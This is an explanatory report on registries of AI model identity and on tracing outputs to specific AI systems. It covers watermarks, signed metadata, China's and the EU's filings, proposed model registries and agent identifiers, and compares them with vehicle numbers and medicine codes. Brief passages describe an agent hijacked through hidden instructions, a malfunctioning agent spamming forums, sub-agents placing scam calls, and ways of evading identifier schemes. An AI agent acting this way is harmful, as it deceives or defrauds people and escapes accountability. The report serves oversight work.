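# Registries of AI model identity and the attribution of outputs to specific systems

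## What does it mean to attribute an output to a specific AI system?

Attributing an AI output means linking it to its source. The output may be a text, an image, a recording, or an action such as a payment or a phone call. A registry of AI model identity is a maintained list that links identifiers to AI models, the companies that develop them, or the cryptographic keys those companies use. Together, attribution and a registry would let someone who finds an unfamiliar video or a suspicious message look up which model produced it and whom to contact.

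Several large AI companies mark what their models produce, partly because European Union law has required it since August 2026, but the marks do not yet form a common scheme. OpenAI's public checker accepts any image, audio file or PDF, but it looks only for signals from OpenAI's own tools. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* points readers to a similar checker for files from Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Whether these marks and checkers could grow into a worldwide scheme depends first on what counts as the source of an output, because most outputs have several sources.

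### The path of one paragraph

Suppose an editor at a travel magazine wants a paragraph on keeping insulin cool during a long flight. The magazine subscribes to a writing app made by a small software company. The company has no model of its own, so the app sends the editor's request, with standing instructions about tone and length, to Claude Opus 5.5 running on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The model returns a paragraph, and the editor changes a few words and pastes it into the magazine's website. A week later, someone with diabetes reads it there.

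"Claude," "Opus 5.5" and the name of the app are all correct answers to the question "Which AI wrote it?", but each refers to something different.

Opus 5.5 here means a model version, one fixed set of trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A product name often covers several versions. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish incidents involving the 9 April 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from incidents involving any version sold under that name. The writing app is an AI system, which is a model together with the software, instructions and tools through which people use it. Anthropic's own chat app is another system, even if it runs the same weights. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) treat two deployments of the same weights as one identity at the level of the model, even if they behave differently.

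An instance is one running use of a system, in this case the editor's session. Chan and colleagues define an instance by a user and a history of interaction, and count a regenerated answer as a new instance because the conversation can continue separately from each version. If the editor pressed "regenerate" twice and published the last draft, the paragraph came from the third instance.

The people and companies involved also have different roles. Anthropic is the provider of the model, and the app's maker is the provider of the system. Amazon hosts the model. The magazine is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system to produce or publish outputs, and the editor is the user. Definitions of "deployer" differ. Chan and colleagues apply the word to an organisation that runs AI systems for users, which here would be the app's maker, while European rules apply it to the party that puts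 the system to use.

Chan and colleagues note that a company that builds its product on another's system has to pass on or link to the other company's identifier, or the final user will never see it. Companies that sell AI systems based on other firms' models will also often need those firms' help to mark outputs at all, according to Wilson Sonsini's law firm alert *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

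### Levels of attribution, and who needs them

| Level | Answer for the insulin paragraph | What else the same answer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI | An AI model generated it | Any output of any generator |
| Provider | Anthropic | Every output of every Claude model |
| Model version | Claude Opus 5.5 | Every output of those weights, through any app |
| Instance | The editor's session in the writing app | Other replies in that session |
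| User | The magazine's account with the app | Everything requested through that account |

The "provider" in the provider row could be either the company that made the model or the company that made the app. If the app switched to another company's model, "Anthropic" would become the wrong answer, but the app's name would still be correct.

Even attributing a text to "some AI" is a matter of degree. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) sets out six grades, from fully human writing through autocomplete and single prompts to long conversations and automated multi-step pipelines. The difference matters in ordinary office work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who drafts a release and has Claude clean it up or translate it could end up with an AI mark on the document.

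A teacher who is suspicious of an essay usually asks only whether some AI wrote it, but the teacher needs to know how the student worked, and no level in the table shows that. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* argues that a mark cannot show misconduct, because a text built on the writer's own ideas may carry the same mark as one that a model produced from start to finish.

A platform that just wants to label synthetic posts also needs to know only that an AI produced them, but dealing with abuse requires more specific attribution. Chan and colleagues imagine an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, which malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. One forum can cancel the agent's access token, but the token does not identify the agent anywhere else, so the agent can keep spamming other forums. An identifier for that instance of the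 agent would let several services report it to the company that runs it.

An incident investigator needs to know both the model version and the instance. If the insulin paragraph gave a dangerous temperature, the fault might lie in the weights, in which case other apps that use the model have the same problem. It might also lie in the app maker's instructions, the editor's request, or text that an attacker slipped into the session. In another of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, a user sets up an agent that creates sub-agents at several companies, and the sub-agents make scam phone calls. If the telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the call record, and each identifier links back to the agent that created it, police can follow the links to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might also find the user by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly.

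Courts generally need to identify a person or a company, which technical evidence does not do. As *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) stresses, people share accounts or lose control of them, and whoever publishes an item may not have generated it. The paper's rule is to stop at the narrowest level that the evidence justifies. The app's records might show that the magazine's account requested the paragraph at a certain minute, but that would leave open who typed the request and who is responsible for the result.

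An app maker that buys an AI service knows which company it pays, but wants to confirm that the model answering is the version in the contract. Developers publish descriptions of their models, called model cards, but Otsuka and colleagues observe that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the running model matches it.

### Four ways to carry or recover origin

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to meeting the EU's marking rules, describes four ways to trace an output to its source.

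Signed metadata is a record stored in a file alongside the content. Providers who sign up to the Code use it to record that the content comes from AI. The Code encourages them to add the system's name, the company and the time, and they may include the model's identifier and version, so the record can cover rows well down the table. Plain text cannot hold such a record. If the app had exported a PDF, the file could have held one, but the record would have been lost when the editor pasted the words into a web page.

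The signature on the record depends on hashes and keys. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from data of any length, and even a tiny change in the data produces a different code. With SHA-256, a common formula, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Keys come in pairs, and the owner publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret.

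A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how a hash and a pair of keys combine to sign a record. A company publishes the numbers 33 and 3 as its public key and keeps 7 as its private key. The hash of its record, shrunk to toy size, is 4. The company raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by cubing 16, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the hash. If someone alters the record so that its hash becomes 9, the check still gives 4, which no longer matches. To sign the altered record, the forger would need the private key, 7. Numbers this small offer no security, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and use those factors to work out the 7. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed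 this exact record, but not that the record is true or complete.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. Anthropic's and Google's text watermarks leave a statistical trace in the choice among equally suitable words, and detecting it requires a secret key. Anthropic applies the mark at the model level, so it remains when the text passes through the cloud host and the app, and when someone copies it. The mark identifies Claude but not the user, organisation or chat, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A watermark also needs enough text to work. The Code exempts texts of under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a single paragraph about insulin could easily be shorter than that.

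Recognizing a model from its output alone requires no preparation by the provider. An analyst looks for a model fingerprint, the set of traits that a model leaves in its outputs without anyone deliberately adding them. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Marra and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that each image generator of a then-common type left its own fingerprint in its pictures. The experts who drafted the Code did not consider such methods mature enough to meet the legal requirements, and left them optional.

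The last route is to store a record of each output when it is generated and compare later. A log keeps the output word for word, while a content fingerprint keeps a compact summary of it, which Wilson Sonsini likens to a hash. Unlike a hash, which changes completely if one pixel is altered, a good content fingerprint still matches after cropping or compression. A content fingerprint belongs to one output, unlike a model fingerprint, which applies to everything a model makes. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, notes that either kind of storage needs a registry database to search. A service's own records can provide more information than the other three routes because they may connect a request to an account and a model version. Their usefulness depends on how long the company keeps them and who it allows to see them.

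### Missed sources and false attributions

A checker can miss a source by failing to link an output to the system that produced it, or make a false attribution by linking the output to a system that didn't. Both errors can occur at any level, so a checker may be right that a text came from AI but wrong about whose AI produced it.

The share of positive results that are correct depends heavily on how common AI outputs are among the items tested. Jia and colleagues describe a detector that catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, in a setting where 1% of items are synthetic. Out of 10,000 items, 100 are synthetic, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 others, so only about 48% of its 189 flags are correct. If half the items were synthetic, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A teacher whose students mostly write their own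 essays is closer to the first case.

Missed and false attributions harm different people. Failing to identify a source leaves an investigator without a lead, while a false attribution may implicate an innocent user. Chan and colleagues warn that such a user may lack the resources or expertise to show where the identification system failed, and they would not use an identifier as the only evidence in an investigation.

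The absence of a detectable mark does not show where an output came from. The text may have come from a person, another company's model, or the model in question if its mark was lost or never added. OpenAI says its own signals may not be found if the content predates them or came from an unsupported product, if an upload stripped the metadata, or if cropping and compression degraded the watermark. Anthropic also lists heavy editing, translation and short passages as causes.

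Finding no mark in a text can still change the estimated probability that it came from AI, if one knows what share of AI outputs carry a detectable mark. If 50 of 100 texts come from AI and a checker finds marks in 25 of those, then 25 of the remaining 75 texts come from AI, so the probability falls from one half to one third. In practice, nobody knows this share for the open internet, and a tool that looks for only one company's marks will detect a much smaller share of AI outputs.

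### A list and a binding

An attribution scheme must keep a list of identities and bind outputs to entries on that list. In Chan and colleagues' proposal, an entry might hold an identifier, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance, and attributes, such as the deployer's name, safety documents or a record of past incidents.

Attributing an output to a system requires both a list of systems and a reliable way to bind the output to one of them. A list alone is not enough, because anyone can type a well-known model's name into a request or under a text. ORCID numbers, which identify academic researchers, have the same weakness in Chan and colleagues' comparison, because no reliable check ties a number to whoever quotes it. Without a list, a reader may find a valid signature but have no way to learn whose key made it.

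Chan and colleagues name three attacks that a binding between an identifier and an output has to withstand. Someone could alter an identifier in transit, invent one and pass it off as a company's, or attach a company's genuine identifier to outputs from elsewhere. Signing the identifier lets recipients detect alteration and invention, but not reuse, since a copied signature is still valid. To prevent reuse, the company has to sign the identifier together with a hash of the output, so that the signature isn't valid for any other output.

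Even a flawlessly bound identifier may point to an entry that is wrong. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it. An identifier for one of those versions would have led the reader to an out-of-date description.

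## Which registries of AI models exist or have been proposed?

China keeps the most extensive public registry of AI services, with more than 1,200 on file by late 2026. The European Union's AI Act includes registration and notification duties. Researchers have proposed confidential national registries of the most powerful models and identifiers for individual chat sessions. Most of these schemes are meant to show officials who is building and selling AI. An investigator tracing an output, such as a paragraph on a website, can use a registry only if the output or its surroundings lead to an entry.

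### China's two sets of filings

Companies in China may have to file both their algorithms and their generative AI services. The algorithm requirement came first, in March 2022, and applied to providers of recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. They must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Since January 2023 the requirement has also covered tools that generate text, voices, music, images or virtual people, and the firms that supply the technology behind them, as Xie, Ren and Zhou explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules.

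An algorithm filing in China gives the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide to filing in Guangzhou. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* counts 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in the registry as of April 2025.

The second set covers generative AI services with the same potential to influence the public. A company applies through its provincial office, which forwards the application to the national regulator, and the regulator publishes a number for each service it accepts. If an app only calls a model already on the list, the company registers it with the local office instead. At the end of 2024 there were 302 filed services and 105 registered apps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services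 Filing List*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 a year later. By 31 October 2026 the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration's (国家网信办) latest notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

When the list of filed services first appeared in April 2024, each entry gave a model name, the company that filed it, the company's region and a registration number, according to DataGuidance's *China*. The model name is often a product name. In July 2026 the regulator announced filings for seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence and AI features from Xiaomi and Samsung, as Xinhua (新华网) reported in *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Such a product can contain several models, and a software update can change them, so the entry identifies the provider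 and product more reliably than the model version.

Unlike the other official registers, China's has a built-in way to get from an app to its entry. The Cyberspace Administration tells providers to show the name of the model they use and its filing or launch number, either prominently or on the product's details page. Someone who sees a suspicious answer in the app can use the number to find the entry in a minute or two, but this doesn't work for an answer copied onto a website, because the number isn't copied with it. When the output is a file, China's separate labelling rules may help, since they require metadata that attributes the file to the system that produced it.

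A model's absence from the list also proves little. The regulator's interim measures for generative AI services, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so a model that serves only foreign customers needs no entry. It was also not always clear in practice who had to file. In the spring of 2024, lawyers who had guided companies through the algorithm filings told ChinaTalk, for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, that the procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing.

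### Registers in Europe and in city governments

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, provides for a database of high-risk AI systems. The Act defines high risk by use, including uses in critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement and migration. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes the database as mainly a directory of contacts, with the Act's safety requirements set out elsewhere. An investigator who already knows which system a school used to grade an exam could find its provider there. But the listed uses don't cover most of the tools that produce the texts and pictures people want to trace, such as an app that writes travel articles.

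For the largest general-purpose models, the Act requires companies to notify the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models, once a model's training passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Act also provides for a public list of the models that the Commission classes as posing systemic risk. Readers can use the list to confirm that a model exists and who made it, but only if they already know its name.

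Some cities keep registers of the algorithms their departments use. New York's began with a mayor's order in 2019 and recorded each tool's name, agency, purpose, function and date of first use. These registers are small, but they are better than the larger ones for tracing an output to a system. A resident who receives a decision from the housing department already knows which agency sent it and can look up the tools that agency uses.

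### Confidential registries of the most powerful models

In July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They proposed requiring developers to register any model near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. Developers would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model itself and the data files. A company that gave deceptive or inadequate answers could lose its registration.

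Hadfield and colleagues preferred a confidential registry, with details disclosed only to governments, to protect trade secrets and encourage innovation. A draft of the EU's AI Act would have put details of such models in a public database. Governments would enforce registration by banning the use of unregistered models as well as their deployment. If OpenAI had to register GPT-4's successor and did not, a hospital that bought access to the model would also be breaking the law. Customers would therefore ask their suppliers for proof of registration.

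The proposed registry would do little to help an official trace a suspicious text, since descriptions of training data and model size do not link a text to a model. Hadfield and colleagues also expect most of those who register to mean no harm, which they regard as a benefit because it directs attention to those who don't register. But this is a weakness for tracing outputs, since the outputs investigators most want to trace would often come from unregistered models.

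Hadfield also co-wrote McKernon and colleagues' much more detailed design. Under their example thresholds, a model would need an entry if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations or at least 10¹⁴ tokens of text or other data, or if it used at least 10¹² parameters at a time while running. They set these thresholds just high enough to exclude every model deployed before January 2024. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations would apply to models that specialise in, or demonstrably make it easier to do harm in, areas such as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or AI that copies and improves itself.

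These thresholds suit a registry aimed at catastrophic risks. Voice cloning and image generation are not among the areas with a lower threshold, so a small model that imitates a relative's voice on the phone would not need an entry. McKernon and colleagues mention the ability to generate deepfakes only as a reason to update the entry of a model that already qualifies.

Developers would register before releasing a model to the public. An entry would list the company's legal name and contact details, the trade name of the model family and, for each version, a unique name, the release date and whether it is still on the market. It would also describe the model's size, training, architecture, security, intended uses and test results, and how the developer monitors it after release.

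McKernon and colleagues propose registering models in families to reduce paperwork. When OpenAI published GPT-3, the name covered eight models whose sizes spanned three orders of magnitude, and by 2024 it could have covered at least fifty. The proposal follows the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a company register several strengths of one medicine together. A developer would file full details only for a family's most capable versions, and would file again when a new version exceeded them by, for example, 20% in size, computing power or training data. If the largest registered version had 500 billion parameters, a version with 550 billion would only need its name added to the list, but one with 610 billion would need a complete new submission. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration would start a new family.

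To discourage developers from putting all their models into one family, every member would have to meet the requirements that apply to the most capable one. A company that added a harmless small model to a powerful family would needlessly subject it to those requirements.

As in the Carnegie proposal, business customers would do much of the enforcing. Makers of phones, search engines and other software would have to check that any qualifying model they used was registered, much as American pharmacies must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. Customers who failed to check would face fines that grew with their use of the model. Developers who failed to register could be fined a share of their annual turnover or a fixed sum for each day of delay.

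McKernon and colleagues expect companies to object that a registry would expose trade secrets, slow their work and lead to heavier regulation. They answer the first objection by keeping nearly everything confidential, and the second by asking mostly for information that developers already have, with updates twice a year. They answer the third by saying that the registry should involve no licences or mandatory standards and is no "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. This third answer is the weakest, because they also list licensing, compulsory off switches and pauses in development among the measures that a registry could make possible, which gives companies that oppose those measures a reason to oppose the registry.

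Part of the registry would be public, so anyone could search for a model and see whether it was registered. Each model would have a unique identifier, and developers would receive digital certificates and a logo to show in their products. These would help someone using an app find the model's entry, as the filing number does in China, but they wouldn't help someone identify which model wrote a paragraph copied from the app. McKernon and colleagues suggest connecting the registry to reports of AI incidents, which would work only if the person reporting already knew which model was involved.

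### Identifiers for running instances

In Chan and colleagues' scheme, each output would carry an identifier for the instance of the AI system that produced it. The company running the system would issue the identifier, because it can see when a session begins. Pressing "new chat" would create a new instance. A saved chat would keep its identifier when reopened, since earlier incidents in the conversation may explain what the system does next. If a customer fine-tuned a model by training it further on their own examples, the result would get a new system identifier linked to the original.

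A person would see the identifier by hovering over an icon in the chat window. An agent would send its identifier with every request to a bank, shop or telephone service, which could check the issuing company's signature and read the attached information. A trusted third party could add its own certificates. For instance, it might inspect an agent's history and certify that no attacker had inserted instructions into it, but it would then see everything the user had asked the agent to do.

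Users gain little from identifying their agents unless others insist on it, so Chan and colleagues consider who could. Governments could require banks to ask for an identifier before an agent makes a large payment. Websites could limit how many requests an unidentified agent may send, or let an identified one skip the puzzles that keep out bots. They cite HTTPS, the system of secure web connections, as a precedent. No central authority enforced it, but it became normal after browsers and search engines began to favour sites that used it. They recommend only limited trials, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without identifiers use services.

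Users could get around the scheme in several ways. Someone could run an agent on their own computer, with no company to issue an identifier, or lend an identifier to someone else. Copying a conversation by hand into a new chat would break the link to the old one. A user could also combine sessions from two companies into a system that neither company could see. For people who run their own agents honestly, Chan and colleagues suggest an automated issuing service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

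For actions such as the scam calls described earlier, the scheme comes closest to what an investigator needs. The copied paragraph remains a problem, because although Chan and colleagues propose putting identifiers in watermarks and metadata, they doubt that either would survive a user's attempt to remove it. The company would also have to keep the information linked to an identifier after the session ended, and the proposal leaves open how long.

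### Standards for the identity of agents

Companies already use technical standards to let software prove its identity to other software, and some of these could carry identifiers for agents. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines in April 2026 and judged only SPIFFE, together with related work on identity for cloud software, ready for production use. Before issuing a short-lived credential, a SPIFFE service checks facts about the program requesting it, such as which software package it was started from and which machine it runs on. The credential shows that the program is a known one, but not which model it uses or what that model will do next.

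Google's A2A protocol, a standard for communication between agents, uses something closer to a registry entry. An agent's operator publishes an "agent card" at a standard web address, listing the agent's name, its skills and how to connect to it. An investigator who has the agent's address from a server log can look up the card. But the operator writes the card, and no outside party vouches for its claims about the model. Even a signed card could name the wrong model. *AID-1* (Watts, 2026), an independent researcher's draft standard, likewise warns that model names and deployment IDs do not establish identity by themselves.

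Otsuka and colleagues find five gaps that no current standard fills:

- An agent's credentials stay valid after an attacker has hijacked it with hidden instructions, because nothing checks the intention behind an action.
- When one agent passes a task to another, and that one to a third, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised the final step.
- Hundreds of copies of an agent can present the same credential.
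- Organisations cannot see much of what they are supposed to govern. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, they monitored or secured 47% of their agents on average, and strict rules can drive employees to use unapproved ones.
- Nobody has established what it would cost to run cryptographic checks on very large numbers of agents.

The second and third gaps matter most for attribution. If credentials have been copied, a bank's record might lead to the right entry but not show which of hundreds of instances made the payment. An investigator facing a broken chain of delegation might identify the agent that made the payment but not the person who started the task. Organisations often identify agents less precisely than the standards allow. In the same survey, about 46% of organisations ran agents on shared access keys, which do not distinguish one agent from another even inside the company.

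### When is a hosted model still the same model?

Anyone who runs a registry has to decide what one entry stands for. This is difficult for a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers, because the company can rename or alter it without the user noticing. JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, lists four Alibaba Cloud models behind its AI service in China. Two have general names, Qwen-Max and Qwen-Max-Longcontext. The other two, Tongyi-jetbrains-chat-plus-v1 and Tongyi-jetbrains-completion-v1, have JetBrains in their names and are offered as the LingMa question-answering and completion models. An outsider cannot tell from the names whether these two were trained separately or are existing models under new names.

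A registry could identify a hypothetical model called Heron by its product name or by a hash of the file that contains its weights. Suppose the company that sells access to Heron compresses it to save memory, storing each weight with fewer digits so that 0.7312 becomes 0.73. The compressed model gives almost the same answers, but its file has a completely different hash. Other changes affect the name and the hash differently.

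| What the company does | Hash of the weights file | Product name |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses the model | Changes | Stays the same |
| Retrains the model without announcing it | Changes | Stays the same |
| Also sells the same weights as "Heron Legal" | Stays the same | A second name appears |
| Rewrites the model's standing instructions | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Adds a router that sends easy questions to a smaller model | Depends on the question | Stays the same |

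A hash of the model's weights changes even when the model is compressed harmlessly, but stays the same when the model is given new instructions that could change every answer. A second hash, taken from the instructions, would detect that change. Otsuka and colleagues list a hash of the instructions as a typical way to identify an agent, and a hash of the weights as a typical way to identify a model. They also describe a proposed framework that includes a hash of the model's parameters in an agent's credential, so any change to the model invalidates the credential. The company would then have to issue a new credential each time it compressed Heron, even though its customers would hardly notice a difference.

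Chan and colleagues would change a system's identifier whenever its underlying model changed, so ChatGPT running on GPT-4 would have a different identifier from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. If a router chose the model for each question, the identifier might have to change from one question to the next. McKernon and colleagues would be less strict, listing both the original and the compressed Heron by name under one family and requiring a full description of only the more capable one.

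The best choice depends on the purpose. An investigator looking into a dangerous answer from Heron would start with the family, to reach users of every closely related version. A hospital that wanted only the version it had tested would need the hash. The weights never leave the company's servers, so the hospital could not calculate the hash itself and would have to trust the company's figure or ask for technical proof of which model answered.

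A registry could combine the two by listing, under each product name, the hashes of the weights and instructions in use and the dates they changed. Someone who knew that Heron wrote a paragraph on the afternoon of 4 March could then look up what was running at the time. If Heron had a router, the registry would list two candidates, and only the company's log of that request could show which one wrote the paragraph.

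## How do vehicle numbers, medicine codes and website certificates work?

Cars, packs of prescription medicine and websites all carry identifiers that someone can check. A carmaker gives every vehicle a 17-character number, and a drug company prints a unique code on every pack. A website has a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to its domain name. It gets the certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to make such statements.

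Like an AI registry, these schemes have to stop people from attaching an identifier to the wrong thing. They handle copied identifiers very differently, mainly because they differ in who checks the identifier and when.

| | Vehicle number | Medicine code (EU) | Website certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns it | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | A certificate authority |
| What binds it to the thing | Markings on the car | Printing on a sealed pack | A private key on the site's server |
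| Who checks it, and when | Officials, insurers and buyers, now and then | The pharmacist, when dispensing | The browser, at every connection |
| What happens to a copy | It passes until someone compares cars or records | It fails once a pharmacy has retired the original | It doesn't work without the private key |

### Vehicle identification numbers

American carmakers began numbering vehicles in 1954, each in its own format. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required them all to use a standard 17-character vehicle identification number, or VIN. A VIN uses digits and capital letters except I, O and Q, which are easy to confuse with 1 and 0.

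In the made-up VIN 1M8GDM9AXKP042788, the first three characters identify the manufacturer, and the leading 1 stands for the United States. The next five, GDM9A, are the manufacturer's own code for details such as the body and engine. X is a check digit. K gives the model year, which could be 1989 or 2019 because the year codes repeat every 30 years. In a passenger car, the seventh character shows which, since a digit there means a year before 2010. P stands for the factory, and 042788 is the serial number.

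SAE International, an engineering society, assigns codes to manufacturers, which then number their own cars without a central office approving each VIN. Companies that make fewer than 1,000 vehicles a year share codes ending in 9, and three later characters in the VIN distinguish them. The supply of codes still ran low, and after a petition from SAE, NHTSA's *Vehicle Identification Number Requirements* (2008) changed the format slightly so that the system could last at least another 30 years.

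The manufacturer code shows which company is responsible for a car, which may not be obvious from where the car was built. Opel cars built in Spain, Poland or South Korea had German codes, and newer models got French codes after Opel joined the French group PSA. Under the US rule in J. J. Keller's *565.13 General requirements* (2025), a firm that alters a finished vehicle must keep the original manufacturer's number. Chan and colleagues would instead give a fine-tuned model a new identifier, which makes sense because fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far more than a minor alteration, such as adding a roof rack, changes a car.

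Once a car is on the road, government offices record its VIN with the owner's name. According to J. J. Keller, people also use the number to track recalls, thefts and insurance.

The check digit helps catch mistakes in writing down a VIN. To calculate it, one replaces each letter with a fixed value (A is 1, M is 4), multiplies each value by the weight for its position, and adds up the results. The check digit's own position has a weight of 0, so it does not affect the sum.

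| Part of the VIN | Each value × its weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1M8 | 1×8 + 4×7 + 8×6 | 84 |
| GDM9A | 7×5 + 4×4 + 4×3 + 9×2 + 1×10 | 91 |
| X (check digit) | Weight 0 | 0 |
| KP042788 | 2×9 + 7×8 + 0×7 + 4×6 + 2×5 + 7×4 + 8×3 + 8×2 | 176 |

The totals add up to 351. Dividing 351 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, which the VIN shows as X because there is room for only one character. If a clerk swaps the 4 and the 2 near the end, the sum becomes 349 and the remainder becomes 8. The X doesn't match the new remainder, so a computer can reject the number.

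One wrong digit always changes the remainder, because 11 is a prime number and none of the weights is a multiple of it. The check misses a few other errors. For instance, S has the value 2, so typing 2 instead of S leaves the remainder unchanged. About one in eleven random numbers also passes.

If thieves give a stolen car the number of a legally owned car of the same model, every character is correct, including the check digit X, so the sum is still 351 and the check succeeds. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 565.13* (2014) describes the check digit as a way to "verify the accuracy of the transcription", and a cloned number is an accurate transcription. The formula is also public, so a forger who invents a number can give it a valid check digit.

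To find a cloned car, someone has to examine it or compare records. Manufacturers mark the VIN in several places, such as the windscreen, the frame and the door pillar, and an inspector can check whether they match. A registration office could notice a second car with a VIN it had already registered, but would probably miss it if the first car were registered in another country. The check digit is compulsory in North America and China but not in Europe, which suggests that a vehicle scheme needs it less than it needs registration.

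### Medicine codes in Europe

Since February 2019, EU law has required packs of prescription medicine to have a square barcode and a seal that shows whether anyone has opened the pack. The barcode contains a product code, a serial number, a batch number and an expiry date.

The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) describes how medicine codes work in Europe. The manufacturer uploads each pack's code to a European hub, which connects to databases in each country. When a pharmacist scans the pack, the national database shows whether the code exists and is still active. If it is, the pharmacist dispenses the medicine and retires the code, and anyone who scans that code again gets an alert.

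An invented code fails immediately because no database contains it. A copied code passes only if a pharmacy scans the fake before the genuine pack. Scanning the genuine pack later sets off an alert that two packs share a code. By then, a patient may already have the fake.

In October 2023 the system detected fake pens of the diabetes medicine Ozempic. The pens had German labels, and their batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers came from genuine packs, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). When staff scanned the packs, the serial numbers showed as inactive. A check digit would not have exposed the fakes, because the numbers themselves were valid.

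The method depends on pharmacists retiring the codes. In September 2023 they failed to retire the codes on 26% of the packs they dispensed. Some told the Commission's consultants that scanning set off too many possibly false alerts, which delayed their work and annoyed patients. Hospital pharmacies handle so many packs that they found scanning each one too burdensome.

By December 2025 pharmacists were retiring about 90% of codes, according to Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*, a presentation from the European Medicines Verification Organisation, which runs the hub. A forger could exploit the remaining tenth, because a code that nobody retires can stay active after the patient has finished the medicine, and a fake pack with the same code would then pass verification.

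False alerts were the main early problem. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that the rate was 3% at one point, which could have left up to 2,000 products in short supply if pharmacies had turned away every flagged pack. The organisations behind the system wanted the rate to fall at least a hundredfold. Until it did, they asked countries to allow "stabilisation periods", in which a pharmacist could check a flagged pack and dispense it anyway. Six countries still allowed this in March 2024.

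According to the Commission, the main causes of false alerts are mistakes in the data that manufacturers upload, scanner problems, and pharmacists retiring the same pack twice. By December 2025 the rate was 0.08%, still above the target of 0.05%. The target seems achievable, since Finland's rate in 2025 was about 0.01%, or one alert per 10,000 checks, according to the country's verification organisation (FiMVO, 2026).

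If the 0.08% rate applies to all of the system's roughly 14 billion transactions a year, it produces about 11 million alerts. Between 2019 and the Commission's report in 2024, EMA recorded 11 confirmed cases of falsified medicines, counting only medicines authorised for the whole EU. One case can involve many packs, but a pharmacist who gets an alert will usually be right to suspect the data or the scanner. AI detectors have the same problem with false alerts when people wrote most of the texts they examine.

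The Commission wrote in 2024 that it could not yet assess the system's effect, partly because countries count cases differently. All the national authorities that answered its consultants' survey thought their legal supply chain was already safe before the system began. Most known fakes turn up outside that chain, often on unauthorised websites, where no pharmacist scans them. The most likely benefit is that the system keeps fakes in the illegal trade, which protects people who use real pharmacies but not people who buy elsewhere.

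Retiring codes also requires a large organisation. The system connects more than 145,000 users in 31 countries, and the companies that hold the licences to sell medicines pay for it. Investigators still have trouble tracing a fake across borders, because each country's database keeps its own records and a full history isn't immediately available. The pharmacies, wholesalers and manufacturers on the management boards also disagree, sometimes enough to block strategic decisions. A worldwide AI scheme would involve more countries and probably more rivals in its management.

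### Medicine codes in the United States

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act became law on 27 November 2013 (Faegre Drinker, *FDA grants small dispensers more time but nobody else*). American medicine packs carry the same four pieces of information as European ones, according to Freyr Solutions' *DSCSA final compliance deadline for small dispensers*, but companies use them differently.

In Europe, a central system checks each medicine pack at the end of the supply chain. In the United States, each company that sells a pack on must send the buyer an electronic record. Morris & Dickson's *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers* explains that companies must also be able to verify suspicious packs electronically and answer when a trading partner asks about one. These requirements give investigators a history of where a pack has been, which the European system does not collect.

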